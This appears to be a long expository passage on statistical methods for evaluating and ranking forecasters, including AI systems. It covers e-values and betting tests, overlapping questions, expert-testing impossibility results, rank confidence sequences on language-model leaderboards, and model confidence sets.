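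*Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration* (Arnold, Henzi and Ziegel, 2021) describes a forecaster who updates a weather model and plans to check it after a year. If she notices a strong bias after six months, she can't test for it in the usual way, because she would be choosing the sample after seeing the data. If she waits, the bias may reverse in the second half of the year and cancel out in the total. With an e-process, she can check the results every day and reject the hypothesis that the forecasts are calibrated as soon as the e-process passes the threshold. Public leaderboards of AI forecasters need this kind of test, since anyone can look at them at any time and announce a winner. However, betting tests usually need more questions than a conventional test to detect the same difference.

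### Claim one: B's probabilities are correct

The raw wealth ratio is an e-process for the claim that B's probabilities are correct. If it reaches 20, an evaluator can reject that claim at the 5% level. Such a rejection is seldom interesting, because real forecasters are always somewhat wrong. It also doesn't show that A is better, since A may profit from B's bad odds even when A's own forecasts are just as bad.

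Chugg and colleagues give an extreme example. Random coin flips can't be compressed, so if a program such as zip shrinks a file of supposedly random bits, that is evidence against their randomness. The number of bits saved is the logarithm of an e-value, and the corresponding bettor uses the probabilities implied by zip's code. The compression exposes a flaw in the null hypothesis, but it doesn't show that zip is a good description of how the bits arose.

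If B forecasts 60% and A forecasts 80%, the two are equally good by the Brier score when the true chance is 70%, because both are equally far from it. The raw ratio of A's probability to B's for the actual outcome then has an expected value of 0.7 × 1.333 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 1.083. An e-value for "A is no better" must average at most one when that claim is true, so the raw ratio is not a valid test of it. The test also fails under the log score, where the two are equally good at a true chance of about 70.7% and the ratio averages 1.089.

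The 8% excess compounds from question to question. Suppose all the questions in a contest have these forecasts and a true chance of 70%, and their outcomes are independent. The chance that A's wealth reaches 20 times B's at some point is then about 81%, whereas a valid test would allow 5%. (The 81% comes from raising the ratio to the power that makes its average exactly one, about 0.066, and applying the argument behind Ville's inequality to the result.) If the true chance is 65%, B is the better forecaster, but the chance that A's wealth reaches 20 times B's at some point is still between 17% and 20%.

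A ratio of 20 shows that A had the better log score on those questions, but it doesn't guarantee that the evaluator has at most a 5% chance of calling A better when it isn't.

Henzi and Ziegel show that the raw ratio is a valid test of a broader claim, that B is at least as good as A under every proper scoring rule. In the example, this claim holds only if the true chance is 60% or less. At 65%, B is better by the Brier score, but some other proper rules would favour A.

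Arnold and colleagues developed e-values to test whether a single forecaster is calibrated. Their tests don't involve a rival and can't rank forecasters. A forecaster who always gives rain a 30% chance can pass despite having no skill, while a better one with a slight bias would eventually fail.

### Claim two: B is at least as good as A on every question

Henzi and Ziegel constructed an e-value for the claim that B's expected score is at least as good as A's on every question, given the information available when they made their forecasts. For a score where lower is better, the factor for one question is

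E = 1 + λ × (B's score − A's score) / M.

Here M is the amount by which A does worse than B if the outcome goes against A, and λ is the fraction of wealth at stake, between 0 and 1. If B is at least as good as A, the expected difference is zero or negative, so E averages at most one. E can't fall below 1 − λ, so the bettor never goes into debt. Henzi and Ziegel prove that any e-value must have this form if its expected value is above one exactly when A is better.

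In the example, A's Brier score is better than B's by 0.12 if the event happens (0.04 against 0.16) and worse by 0.28 if it doesn't (0.64 against 0.36), so M is 0.28. A bettor who thinks the true chance is 80% expects wealth to grow fastest with λ = 1/3, which multiplies wealth by 1 + 0.12/0.84 = 1.143 if the event happens and by 1 − 1/3 = 0.667 if it doesn't.

There is a simpler way to write these factors. Let κ be the true chance at which the two forecasters would be equally good, and π the chance that the bettor believes in. With the best stake, the factor is

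π/κ if the event happens, and (1 − π)/(1 − κ) if it doesn't.

For the Brier score, κ is the midpoint of the two forecasts, here 0.7, so the factor is 0.8/0.7 if the event happens and 0.2/0.3 if it doesn't. The raw ratio divides the same numerators by B's probabilities, 0.6 and 0.4. Henzi and Ziegel's bettor has to beat the midpoint instead of B. If the true chance is 70%, the average factor is 0.7 × 0.8/0.7 + 0.3 × 0.2/0.3 = 1.

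| True chance | Better by Brier score | Average raw ratio | Average of Henzi and Ziegel's factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | B | 1.000 | 0.952 |
| 65% | B | 1.042 | 0.976 |
| 70% | equal | 1.083 | 1.000 |
| 80% | A | 1.167 | 1.048 |

The evaluator may use any π on A's side of the midpoint, as long as they choose it before the outcome is known. A's own forecast isn't always a good choice. In Henzi and Ziegel's simulations, it gave a clearly weaker test than a value halfway between the midpoint and A's forecast, which would be 75% here. A's forecasts in those simulations were too extreme, so a bettor who bet as if they were correct staked too much.

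The weakness of this test is that the claim covers "every question", so rejecting it shows only that A was better at least some of the time. Choe and Ramdas (2023), in *Comparing Sequential Forecasters*, imagine a forecaster who scores 0.1 better than its rival every Sunday and 1 worse on the other six days. A bettor who stakes money only on Sundays will get rich and correctly reject the claim that the rival is at least as good every day, even though the rival scores much better on average and would be the better choice for daily use.

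Henzi and Ziegel compared several statistical methods for turning the output of a weather model into a chance of rain. For next-day forecasts at Frankfurt airport, a general-purpose method had an average Brier score of 0.109, and a simplified logistic model had 0.114. Their test of the claim that the logistic model was at least as good every day gave an e-value of about 160 billion against it. Choe and Ramdas repeated the comparison with their own test, which looked at average performance, and didn't find enough evidence that the general-purpose method was better.

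The every-question test is still useful when one forecaster should never be worse than the other. Choe and Ramdas give the example of a data scientist who makes two sets of forecasts, one using more information or a more sophisticated model. For two unrelated forecasters, few people would believe that one is never worse than the other, so rejecting that claim teaches them little.

### Claim three: B is at least as good as A on average

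Most people who ask which forecaster is better mean better on average. Choe and Ramdas developed a test for this that assumes nothing about how the events arise or how the forecasters work. The true probabilities can change over time, the forecasters can copy each other or change their methods, and the forecasts can influence the events.

For each question, let d be B's Brier score minus A's, so that d is positive when A did better. The quantity of interest is the average of the expected values of d over the questions so far. Nobody can observe it, because nobody knows the true chances, but the average of the actual differences is an estimate of it. Around this estimate Choe and Ramdas put an interval,

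average d so far ± u(V)/t,

where t is the number of questions and V measures how erratic the differences have been. To get V, one subtracts from each d the average of the earlier ones, squares the result and adds up the squares. The function u grows a little faster than the square root of V, so the interval narrows as questions accumulate.

The resulting series of intervals is a confidence sequence. With 95% probability, all the intervals contain the true average at their respective times. For ordinary confidence intervals, the 95% probability applies only to a single time chosen in advance, so someone who checks them repeatedly will probably eventually see one that misses. In Choe and Ramdas's simulation of 10,000 questions, the chance of at least one miss rose far above 5% for ordinary intervals, while their own intervals never missed.

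They also give an e-process for the claim that A is no better on average. If D is A's total lead, the sum of all the d's, the e-process for Brier scores is

exp(λD − ψ(λ)V), with ψ(λ) = (−ln(1 − 2λ) − 2λ)/4,

for a λ between 0 and 1/2. The first term rewards A for being ahead, and the second deducts an allowance for luck, which is larger when the differences are erratic. To see why this is valid, replace D with D minus its expected value. Choe and Ramdas prove that the formula then describes the wealth of a bettor whose bets are fair or worse, so Ville's inequality applies to it. If A really is no better on average, the expected value of D is zero or negative, and subtracting it can only make the result larger. The e-process is therefore never greater than that bettor's wealth, and can't reach 20 more often.

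λ has to be the same for every question. An evaluator who could raise it on Sundays would be back to testing whether A is ever better. In practice Choe and Ramdas average the formula over many values of λ, which preserves the guarantee and avoids having to guess a good one.

A 95% interval excludes zero when the e-process for one of the two directions reaches 40. The threshold is 40 rather than 20 because the 5% risk of error is split between "A is better" and "B is better".

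The method requires a limit on the size of d. Brier scores can't differ by more than 1. Log scores can differ by any amount unless the organisers restrict the forecasts. Metaculus's restriction limits the difference to 6.9.

### Ten years of baseball

Choe and Ramdas applied their method to forecasts of 25,165 Major League Baseball games from 2010 to 2019. They compared the news site FiveThirtyEight with the closing odds of Las Vegas bookmakers, which they converted into probabilities. They also included simple baselines, such as always forecasting a 50% chance. The table shows how each did against the Vegas odds. A negative difference means Vegas was better.

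| Forecaster | 95% interval for average Brier difference | E-value against "Vegas is no better" |
|---|---|---|
| FiveThirtyEight | −0.00265 to −0.00062 | 2,979 |
| Adjusted win percentage | −0.00980 to −0.00596 | over 10,000 |
| Always 50% | −0.01115 to −0.00713 | over 10,000 |

Vegas beat FiveThirtyEight, and an e-value of 2,979 makes luck an unlikely explanation. But the margin is tiny, with the middle of the interval at about 0.0016 Brier points. A forecaster who says 50% for every game is only about 0.009 points behind Vegas, so FiveThirtyEight achieved roughly four-fifths of the bookmakers' improvement over coin-tossing. The intervals lay mostly below zero only after about 10,000 games. On ForecastBench, the gap between the best AI system and the superforecasters is roughly 0.0006 points, less than half the gap between Vegas and FiveThirtyEight.

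A short run of games can easily rank forecasters in the wrong order. Choe and Ramdas list forecasts for the seven games of the 2019 World Series, which the Washington Nationals won by four games to three. The Vegas odds have an average Brier score of 0.295 and FiveThirtyEight has 0.302, where lower is better. An imaginary Nationals fan who always gives the team a 60% to 80% chance of winning scores 0.274, and a constant forecast of 50% scores 0.25, the best of the four.

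These results describe how the forecasters did during those ten years. Choe and Ramdas stress that the results are not predictions of who will do better next season, because the method doesn't assume that the future will resemble the past. Anyone choosing a forecaster for future use has to add that assumption, which is questionable for AI systems because their developers may change them from one month to the next.

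### Questions that overlap

So far we have assumed that each question resolves before the forecasters answer the next one. Baseball comes close to this, but most forecasting tournaments have many questions open at once, which resolve in no particular order. In that case, multiplying the factors can break the guarantee.

Suppose eleven questions are open at the same time, each about a different seat in the same election, and the same national swing will decide them all, so either all eleven events will happen or none will. B gives each a 60% chance, which is correct, and A gives each 80%. If the events happen, the raw ratio is (0.8/0.6)¹¹, or 23.7, which is above the threshold of 20. A therefore has a 60% chance of appearing to prove that B's correct probabilities are wrong. If the questions had come one after another, B would have learned from the first result and moved close to 0 or 100%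 on the rest, and A could not have won the same bet eleven times.

The proof of Ville's inequality fails here because a bettor can't reinvest winnings that haven't arrived. Henzi and Ziegel fix this by keeping separate accounts. If forecasters predict the weather three days ahead, the bettor splits the starting dollar among three accounts. The bettor uses the first for bets on days 1, 4, 7 and so on, the second for days 2, 5, 8, and the third for days 3, 6, 9. Within an account, each bet settles before the next one starts, so the bettor can reinvest the winnings. The total is the average of three products, one for each account, and an average of e-values is always an e-value, however closely the outcomes depend on one another. The same method should work for questions of varying length if no account ever has more than one open question.

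Stopping is also harder because the accounts still contain open bets when the evaluator decides to stop. An evaluator who sees a storm approaching could end the contest just before the losing bets settle. One solution is to place no new bets and wait for the open ones to resolve. Henzi and Ziegel also give a stricter threshold for stopping at once, calculated as if every open bet will lose. If the worst of these bets could cut an account to two-thirds of its value, the total has to reach 30 instead of 20.

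Separate accounts make the test less sensitive because each one compounds over fewer questions. Henzi and Ziegel's results for Zurich airport show this effect in a comparison of a rain-forecasting model with a simplified version of it, at one to five days ahead.

| Days ahead | E-value | Conventional p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61.7 | 0.0003 |
| 2 | 10.3 | 0.00005 |
| 3 | 5.1 | 0.0001 |
| 4 | 2.8 | 0.0015 |
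| 5 | 2.4 | 0.0002 |

The p-values stay very small throughout, while the e-value falls from strong evidence to almost none. Henzi and Ziegel attribute the fall to how the accounts are combined. In the extreme case, all the questions in a tournament are open at once and each account makes only one bet. If there are fifty questions, and B says 60% and A says 80% on each, the average of Henzi and Ziegel's factors cannot exceed 1.14, even if A wins all fifty. An evaluator who assumes the outcomes are independent can multiply the factors instead and recover the lost evidence, but the election example shows what happens if that assumption is wrong.

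The test of who is better on average needs the same accounts, but the claim changes slightly to "A is no better on average within any account". Rejecting that claim might only mean that A was better on, for example, odd-numbered days.

Choe and Ramdas (2026), in *Combining Evidence Across Filtrations*, examine what goes wrong when the evaluator knows more than an account's own record contains. In one simulation, they tested whether a sequence of zeros and ones was random, using an e-process that is valid only when the decision to stop is based solely on certain summaries of the data. They stopped at the first run of five zeros, which the summaries don't reveal. Because the sequence was random, a valid e-process would average at most 1 at that point, but this one averaged 1.39 over 10,000 repetitions.

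Their remedy is to take the highest value each account has reached, shrink it with a formula called an adjuster, and average the results. This gives an e-process that remains valid whatever the evaluator has seen. One such formula turns a peak of m into (m − 1 − ln m)/(ln m)², so a peak of 100 counts as 4.5 and a peak of 1,000 as 20.8. The discount is heavy, but a high enough peak still counts as strong evidence, and the evaluator can stop at any time without waiting for open questions to resolve. For overlapping questions, this settles how to test whether A is ahead. Estimating how far ahead is harder, and Choe and Ramdas's 2023 paper left constructing a tight confidence sequence for that case as an open problem.

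## Whether an ignorant forecaster can pass

When an evaluator tests only one forecaster, someone who knows nothing about the events but knows how the evaluator will judge the forecasts might choose probabilities that are sure to pass. Economists call this problem expert testing. They have found that a forecaster tested alone can nearly always fake competence, and that a well-informed rival usually exposes the deception.

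### Calibration without knowledge

Suppose it rains every other day. Foster and Hart (2023) compare a forecaster who alternates between 100% and 0%, and is always right, with one who says 50% every day. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the first has a Brier score of 0 and the second has 0.25. The Brier score is the sum of two parts. The calibration part measures how far each stated probability is from the frequency of rain on the days when the forecaster stated it. The refinement part measures how mixed the outcomes were on those days, and it accounts for all of the second forecaster's 0.25.

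That forecaster had to know that it rains half the time, but Foster and Vohra (1998) proved in *Asymptotic Calibration* that a forecaster can be calibrated without knowing even that. They treat forecasting as a game against Nature, an imaginary opponent who picks the weather to make the forecasts miscalibrated. If the forecaster follows a fixed rule, Nature wins by making it rain whenever the rule gives less than 50% and keeping it dry otherwise. But a forecaster who randomises can win, because Nature has to choose the weather without knowing which number the forecaster will draw.

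In their survey *Calibration* (2011), Foster and Vohra prove this with the minimax theorem, which applies to games where one player's gain is the other's loss. Here the forecaster, who can only state whole percentages, plays against Nature, which chooses the weather. If Nature had to announce its plan first, including any randomising, the forecaster could work out the chance of rain each day and round it. Over enough days, the expected calibration error would be at most 0.01. By the minimax theorem, going second is no advantage in such a game if both players can randomise. The forecaster therefore has a single randomised plan that keeps the expected error equally small whatever the weather.

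Stricter versions of the test don't help much. If the weather repeats two dry days and two wet ones, a constant forecast of 50% is calibrated on odd days and on even days, but not on days that follow two dry ones, when it always rains. An evaluator could check many such subsets of days, but according to the survey, an ignorant forecaster can eventually be calibrated on every subset that a computer program could pick out from past outcomes.

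### Sandroni's theorem

Sandroni (2003), in *The reproducible properties of correct forecasts*, extended the result to almost any test. The theorem requires that the evaluator reach a verdict after a finite number of questions, and that a forecaster who states the true probabilities be likely to pass, whatever those probabilities are. If a truthful forecaster has at least a 95% chance of passing, an ignorant one can randomise its forecasts so that it also has at least a 95% chance on every possible sequence of outcomes.

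The proof uses the same game. If Nature announced its plan, the forecaster could state the probabilities that the plan implies and would be likely to pass. This would hold even if Nature chose at random among several kinds of weather, because the overall chances would still be true probabilities. The minimax theorem then gives one strategy that works against every plan.

In a one-day test, the evaluator must pass someone who says 70% whether or not it rains, because failing them on either outcome would mean failing a truthful forecaster at least 30% of the time. The same is true of someone who says 50%, so an ignorant forecaster can pass by saying that. Over ten days, saying 50% every day no longer guarantees a pass, because the evaluator can fail it on a few sequences, such as ten dry days in a row. The ignorant forecaster then has to randomise among forecasts that fail on different sequences.

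Pomatto (2021), in *Testable forecasts*, gives an example relevant to betting. The evaluator passes anyone who gives the actual outcomes a higher probability than a known benchmark does. If the benchmark is a fair coin tossed ten times, it gives each of the 1,024 possible sequences a probability of 1/1,024. The ignorant forecaster picks one sequence at random, declares it impossible, and gives each of the others 1/1,023. This beats the benchmark unless the chosen sequence comes up, so the forecaster passes with a probability of 1,023/1,024. In practice, the forecaster says almost exactly 50% for each toss, but if the first nine match the chosen sequence, it gives a 100% probability that the tenth will not.

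The forecaster ends only 0.1% richer than the benchmark, so the evaluator could demand a much larger lead. By Ville's inequality, if the coin is fair, an ignorant forecaster has at most a 5% chance of reaching 20 times the benchmark's wealth. But a forecaster who knows that the coin is fair can't reach that level either, so this test violates Sandroni's second condition. Stewart (2009) accepts a similar drawback in *Nonmanipulable Bayesian Testing*, where the benchmark is the evaluator's own opinion, updated as outcomes arrive. Informed forecasters fail that test when the evaluator quickly learns the true probabilities without them.

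### Other ways round the theorem

Keeping the test secret doesn't help. Foster and Vohra point out in their survey that the forecaster can treat a secret test as a random draw from known ones, and such a mixture still satisfies Sandroni's conditions. Running the test for longer doesn't help either, since Shmaya proved that an ignorant forecaster can pass practically any test of one forecaster's successive predictions, even one that never has to end. *Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2008) notes that some tests do stop ignorant forecasters, but these have to use predictions for histories that never happened. Such predictions are hard to get from a person but easier to get from an AI system, which an evaluator could run on invented histories.

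The theorem also doesn't show that the ignorant strategy is practical. The survey describes a test by Fortnow and Vohra in which the outcomes spell out a large number followed by its factors. An ignorant forecaster can pass only by factoring such numbers, which is much harder than faking calibration. Researchers generally don't expect to find a fast way to factor them on an ordinary computer.

Pomatto's solution is to limit which probabilities could be true. Suppose everyone knows that the events are tosses of one coin with a fixed but unknown bias. The forecaster has to name a bias, and passes by giving the observed tosses a higher probability than a benchmark does. The benchmark starts by treating every bias as equally likely and updates after each toss. If 500 of 1,000 tosses are heads, a forecaster who named 50% gave the sequence about 25 times the probability that the benchmark did.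 One who named 60% gave it a probability nearly 30 million times smaller than the benchmark's. The ignorant forecaster can no longer hedge, because the test doesn't allow a mixture of biases as an answer. Nobody has a comparable theory to limit the possible probabilities for elections or wars.

A proper scoring rule doesn't avoid the theorem either, because the evaluator doesn't know the best achievable score. Foster and Vohra conclude that such rules can compare two forecasters but can't validate a single forecaster.

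### What an informed rival changes

Suppose a single coin toss decides whether the climate is wet, with a 90% chance of rain every day, or dry, with a 10% chance. A forecaster who doesn't know the result can say 50% on the first day, 82% after one wet day and 89% after two. These probabilities are correct given what she knows, so a test that passes truthful forecasters has to pass her too. But a rival who knows that the climate is wet will say 90% from the start, and the evaluator can see the difference between their forecasts.

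Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008) give roughly this explanation in *Comparative Testing of Experts* for why comparing forecasters reverses the impossibility result. Their test picks the forecaster who would be richer after betting. They assume that one forecaster knows the true probabilities and reports them. Whatever the other one does, it is then very likely that either the informed forecaster wins or the uninformed one gave nearly the same forecasts on all but a fixed number of questions. That number depends on the thresholds chosen for "nearly" and "very likely", but not on the events, the uninformed forecaster's strategy or the length of the contest.

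The informed forecaster's odds are correct, so the uninformed forecaster's relative wealth doesn't grow on average. Every clear disagreement changes that relative wealth by a noticeable percentage, and such changes can only keep happening if it shrinks towards zero.

The climate example shows why the exception for similar forecasts is needed. The uninformed forecaster learns the climate within days, and the informed one never gets more than twice as rich. The exception does little harm, because a forecaster that nearly matches the truth is almost as useful, even if it does so by copying.

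The assumption that someone knows the truth matters more. Feinberg and Stewart (2008) point out in *Testing Multiple Forecasters* that Al-Najjar and Weinstein's test can't stop joint manipulation when all the forecasters are strategic. Their own test uses the days when one forecaster said 40% and another said 30%. The frequency of rain on those days can't be both, so if the disagreement keeps happening, at least one of them must fail. A strict version stops two ignorant forecasters from both passing except on a rare set of outcome sequences, though it also fails some informed forecasters. It works only if the forecasters randomise independently. If they can coordinate, they can act as a single forecaster, and the impossibility result for single forecasters applies again.

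### A test that is almost unique

Kavaler and Smorodinsky (2019), in *A Cardinal Comparison of Experts*, ask what a good comparison should look like when nobody knows whether either forecaster is right. After each outcome, their evaluator states a number between 0 and 1 for how much to favour the first forecaster over the second. They require three properties:

- **Anonymity:** swapping the forecasters swaps the result.
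- **Freedom from error:** a forecaster who believes its own probabilities must think it unlikely that the evaluator will end up strongly favouring the rival. For example, it must see at most a 1 in 19 chance of ending below 5%.
- **Reasonableness:** if one forecaster thinks an event much more likely than the other does, it must think it possible that the event will happen and the evaluator will then favour it. This rules out always answering 50%.

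They prove that one test has all three properties. It gives the share of the money that the first forecaster would hold if the two started with equal wealth and bet by Kelly's rule. For example, Bob's share after the home win is 61.5%.

Kavaler and Smorodinsky also prove that their test is essentially unique. Any other anonymous and reasonable test that has a different long-run result, on outcomes to which either forecaster gives a positive probability, is not free from error. Al-Najjar and Weinstein's test fails in this way. Suppose A correctly gives rain a 90% chance on the first day, B gives it 100%, and they agree on every later day. If it rains on the first day, B will always have given the observed weather a slightly higher probability than A did, so Al-Najjar and Weinstein's test always picks B. Kavaler and Smorodinsky's test gives B only 52.6%.

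Uniqueness is a weaker argument for betting than it may seem. It concerns only the long run, so two tests that satisfy it can differ after 200 questions. It also doesn't settle the choice between the log score and the Brier score when both forecasters are wrong. In Roulston and Smith's example, the forecasters say 5% and 47.5%, and the true probability is 25%. Over many such questions, both forecasters would consider the actual frequency practically impossible, and the theorem doesn't restrict the result in such cases.

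No test can always identify the right forecaster with certainty. In the climate example, the informed forecaster's share of the money never rises above two-thirds, however long the contest lasts. In an earlier paper, *On comparison of expert* (2017), Kavaler and Smorodinsky show that an error-free test must sometimes be inconclusive in such cases. But when the forecasters keep disagreeing clearly, the 2019 test is very likely to strongly favour an informed forecaster after a limited number of disagreements.

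### The better of two wrong forecasters

Kavaler and Smorodinsky stress that their test only compares forecasters with each other. Suppose a fair coin decides whether it rains each day, and one forecaster always says 60% while the other always says 10%. If it rains on five of the first ten days, the first forecaster is already 135 times as rich as the second. It will win every long contest between them, even though the true chance of rain is 50%.

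| Forecast | Calibration part | Refinement part | Brier score | Average log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.26 | −0.714 |
| 10% | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.41 | −1.204 |
| 50% | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | −0.693 |

Adding contestants who say 70% and 80% wouldn't help, because the 60% forecaster would beat them too. The market price wouldn't help, because it can't fall outside the range of the forecasts. But after 500 days, half of them wet, a contestant who said 50% would be about 27,000 times as rich as the 60% forecaster.

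An evaluator who knows nothing about the weather can create that contestant. Foster and Hart's *Calibeating* gives a simple procedure that removes the calibration part of any forecaster's Brier score in the long run. Whenever the forecaster says 60%, the procedure gives the frequency of rain on the earlier days when the forecaster said 60%. In this example, that frequency soon approaches 50%. Organisers could enter a corrected copy of each leading AI system in the contest, and a copy that beat its original would reveal a consistent bias in the original.

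A calibration check catches only errors that show up when the evaluator groups questions by the stated probability. Suppose every AI system in a contest gives a 20% chance to coups in two regions, when the true chance is 10% in one and 30% in the other. With equal numbers of questions from each region, about 20% of the events happen, so the systems look well calibrated. Because they all agree, they place no bets on these questions, and their wealth doesn't change. The evaluator could find the error by separating the regions, but may have no reason to suspect that the region matters when every system knows more about politics than the evaluator does.

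Superforecasters could once provide an outside check on such errors. They may still be useful after AI systems overtake them, because a forecaster who is worse overall can still know something that all the others have missed. A human who knew the true chances in both regions would gain about 3% per question on each system there, even while losing to them on all other questions.

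## From pairwise bets to a ranking

To compare two forecasters, an evaluator tracks one wealth for the bet that A is better than B and another for the bet that B is better than A. Comparing M forecasters takes M(M − 1) wealths, so six forecasters need 30 and twenty need 380. By Ville's inequality, each wealth has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 if the forecaster favored by the bet isn't better. With twenty equally good forecasters, up to 19 wealths would still reach 20 on average, each giving a false result. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, multiplies the threshold by the number of bets. For 380 bets, the threshold rises from 20 to 7,600, which brings the chance of even one false result back to at most 5%.

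ForecastBench already has this problem. *The Copier Line*, a pseudonymous analysis (Dominus, 2026), tested whether each of 527 entries had beaten the market price on market questions. The two that stood out were Cassi's system (p = 0.004) and the superforecasters' median (p = 0.017). Neither result remained significant after a correction for running 527 tests. Dominus still takes them seriously because other people had singled out those two entries before the analysis.

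### Testing whole orderings

In *Rank Confidence Sequences*, Khosravi and Huo (2026) turn pairwise wealths into a ranking. With 95% probability, all claims in the ranking are correct at every moment, however often people look at it. The method applies to models that answer the same questions and get a score between 0 and 1 on each, where higher is better. For forecasts, the score could be one minus the Brier score. A model's ability is its average score, and its rank is one plus the number of models with higher ability.

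For each question, let d be A's score minus B's. A bettor who backs A multiplies their wealth by 1 + λd, where λ is the stake. Nobody knows the best stake in advance, so Khosravi and Huo start five bettors with one unit each, give them stakes of 0.03, 0.06, 0.12, 0.25 and 0.5, and average their wealth. If A forecasts 80% and B forecasts 60%, d is 0.12 if the event happens and −0.28 if it doesn't. The bettor with the 0.5 stake then multiplies their wealth by 1.06 or 0.86. If A is no better than B and the questions are independent draws from one population, d is zero or negative on average, so none of the five can expect a profit.

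Using a range of stakes matters because, as in Kelly's example, staking too much loses money in the long run even when A is better. In one simulation, six models had accuracies between 50% and 60%. After 20,000 questions, bets at a single stake of 0.25 had detected 7 of the 15 pairwise differences between the models, while bets at all five stakes had detected 14.

When the questions form a fixed set in random order, the bettors can also use the score so far, much as a card counter uses the cards already dealt. Suppose A leads by 5 points after 90 of 100 questions. If A isn't better overall, B must outscore A by at least 5 points on the last ten, an average of at least 0.5 per question. The bettors can therefore demand odds that pay them whenever A does better than losing a question by 0.5 points.

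The next step tests complete orderings of the models, including those with ties. Each ordering implies several claims of the form "A is no better than B", and Khosravi and Huo average the wealths from betting against those claims. They average the wealths instead of multiplying them because the scores on shared questions may depend on each other. If an ordering is true, all of its claims are true, and its average has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. They permanently eliminate an ordering when its average reaches 20. Only one ordering is true, so the chance of eliminating it is at most 5%, no matter how many false ones they test.

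Suppose three forecasters have bet for a while. The wealth for A over B is 90, for A over C it is 200, and for B over C it is 10. The three opposite bets have lost almost everything. Here are six of the 13 possible orderings:

| Ordering, best first | Wealths that count against it | Average | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | survives |
| A, C, B | 0, 0, 10 | 3.3 | survives |
| A, then B and C tied | 0, 0, 0, 10 | 2.5 | survives |
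| B, A, C | 0, 0, 90 | 30 | eliminated |
| A and B tied, then C | 0, 0, 0, 90 | 22.5 | eliminated |
| all tied | 0, 0, 0, 10, 90, 200 | 50 | eliminated |

The other seven orderings place C tied with A or above it, and all have averages over 50. Every remaining ordering puts A first, so the evaluator can certify that A is better than both B and C. B and C could each be second or third. The Bonferroni threshold for three forecasters is 120, so with that correction the evaluator could not have certified A's lead over B.

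In a larger field, an evaluator can find the range of ranks each forecaster could hold by counting its certified results. If a forecaster is certified as worse than four of its nineteen rivals and better than ten, it ranks between 5th and 10th. Khosravi and Huo also sort models into tiers by the longest chain of certified results above each one. A model in tier 3 has a certified superior that itself has a certified superior, so it ranks third or lower. A model in tier 1 is not necessarily among the best, because the tier includes any model with too little data for a certified result.

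Eight models have 545,835 possible orderings and twenty have about 2.7 × 10²¹, so larger groups need integer programming or a shortcut. Testing whole orderings certifies only slightly more pairs than the simpler Bonferroni correction. In simulations with six models, it certified about 7% more after 500 questions and at most 3% more after 4,000.

### Results on language-model leaderboards

Khosravi and Huo simulated six equally accurate models answering 2,000 questions and checked the ranking 200 times as the answers came in. Standard rank intervals, which are designed for a single check at the end, were wrong at least once in 30% of runs with one common test and 51% with another. The new method was wrong at least once in 1.6% of runs. With only one planned check, the standard intervals were wrong in 3.3% and 3.6% of runs, so the repeated checks caused the higher error rates. Errors were rarer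 when the models differed slightly in accuracy. The tied case is worrying because AI forecasters may all end up close to the same limit of predictability.

They then used the scores of 395 language models on six sets of test questions, taken from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking. The final scores were already known, so they could check each certified pair. The table shows the share of true differences that the method had certified.

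| Question set | Questions | Top 20 models, halfway | All 395 models, halfway | All 395 models, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 14,042 | 50% | 86% | 99.6% |
| HellaSwag | 10,042 | 49% | 77% | 99.2% |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 22% | 78% | 98.9% |
| WinoGrande | 1,267 | 2% | 26% | 95.5% |
| ARC-Challenge | 1,172 | 0% | 48% | 97.0% |
| TruthfulQA | 817 | 17% | 55% | 97.0% |

The high figures at the end are less impressive than they look, because the method treats a model's average on the whole set as its true ability, which leaves almost nothing to infer by the last question. The halfway figures for the top twenty are more relevant to forecasting, where a season may have only a few hundred questions and the strongest entrants are close in ability. On ARC-Challenge, almost 600 questions weren't enough to certify any difference among the top twenty.

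The method also reduces computation, because an evaluator can stop running a model once that model's position is clear. Deciding whether each of the 395 models belonged in the top three took 6.2% of the full MMLU evaluation, since most models were far from the boundary. Among the twenty best models, it took 31%. In a simulation with twenty models, dropping each one as soon as its top-three status was settled took 22% of a full evaluation, compared with 84% when all twenty ran until every status was settled.

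### Keeping only the possible winners

Someone choosing a forecaster may only need to know which ones could be the best, not the full ranking. *Sequential model confidence sets* (Arnold, Gavrilopoulos and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that starts with every candidate and removes those with too much evidence against their being the best. The evidence against a candidate is the average wealth of several bets, one for each rival, that the rival is better, corrected for the number of candidates. With a threshold of 10, there is at least a 90% chance that the method never removes a best forecaster.

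"Best" can mean best on every question, best on average at every point in the contest, or best on average up to now. A contest may have no forecaster that meets either of the first two standards, but at least one always meets the third. Which forecasters meet it can change, so Arnold and colleagues use a separate construction that allows a removed forecaster to return. All three versions require limits on the score differences, but the questions don't have to be independent or in random order, and forecasters may change their methods during the contest.

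In a simulation with 49 forecasters, one of whom always gave the correct probabilities, an average of about eight remained after 1,000 outcomes. The correct forecaster remained in all 1,000 runs. An older method that assumes a fixed sample size kept the correct forecaster only about 80% of the time, although its nominal rate was 90%.

Arnold and colleagues also studied nine ways of forecasting wind gusts at 166 German weather stations. The methods were trained on data up to 2015, and the weather model that supplied their inputs later had three major updates. At 55 stations, some methods fell behind and later became competitive again. AI forecasters may behave similarly when their developers change the model or its search tools, so the most useful meaning of "best" for them is probably "best on average up to now".

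### When results go in a circle

Many rankings of language models come from battles, in which two models answer the same prompt and a person picks the better answer. Gu, Sun and colleagues (2026) test these results with e-processes in *Anytime-Valid Inference for Online Ranking of Large Language Models*. Their method, SERPANT, uses earlier results to choose later battles, so people spend more time comparing models that are hard to separate. Its guarantee holds no matter when the evaluator stops. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) also ranks models using battles chosen this way, but its guarantee is approximate and relies on large samples.

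Bets between forecasters resemble battles, except that the outcome decides who wins. The results can be circular if each pair bets on different questions. Suppose three forecasters have these average Brier scores, where lower is better:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| Economics | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Sport | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.10 |

If A meets B on politics, B meets C on economics and C meets A on sport, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. No ranking fits all three results. If all three instead answer the same questions, with equal numbers from each topic, they tie with an average of 0.15.

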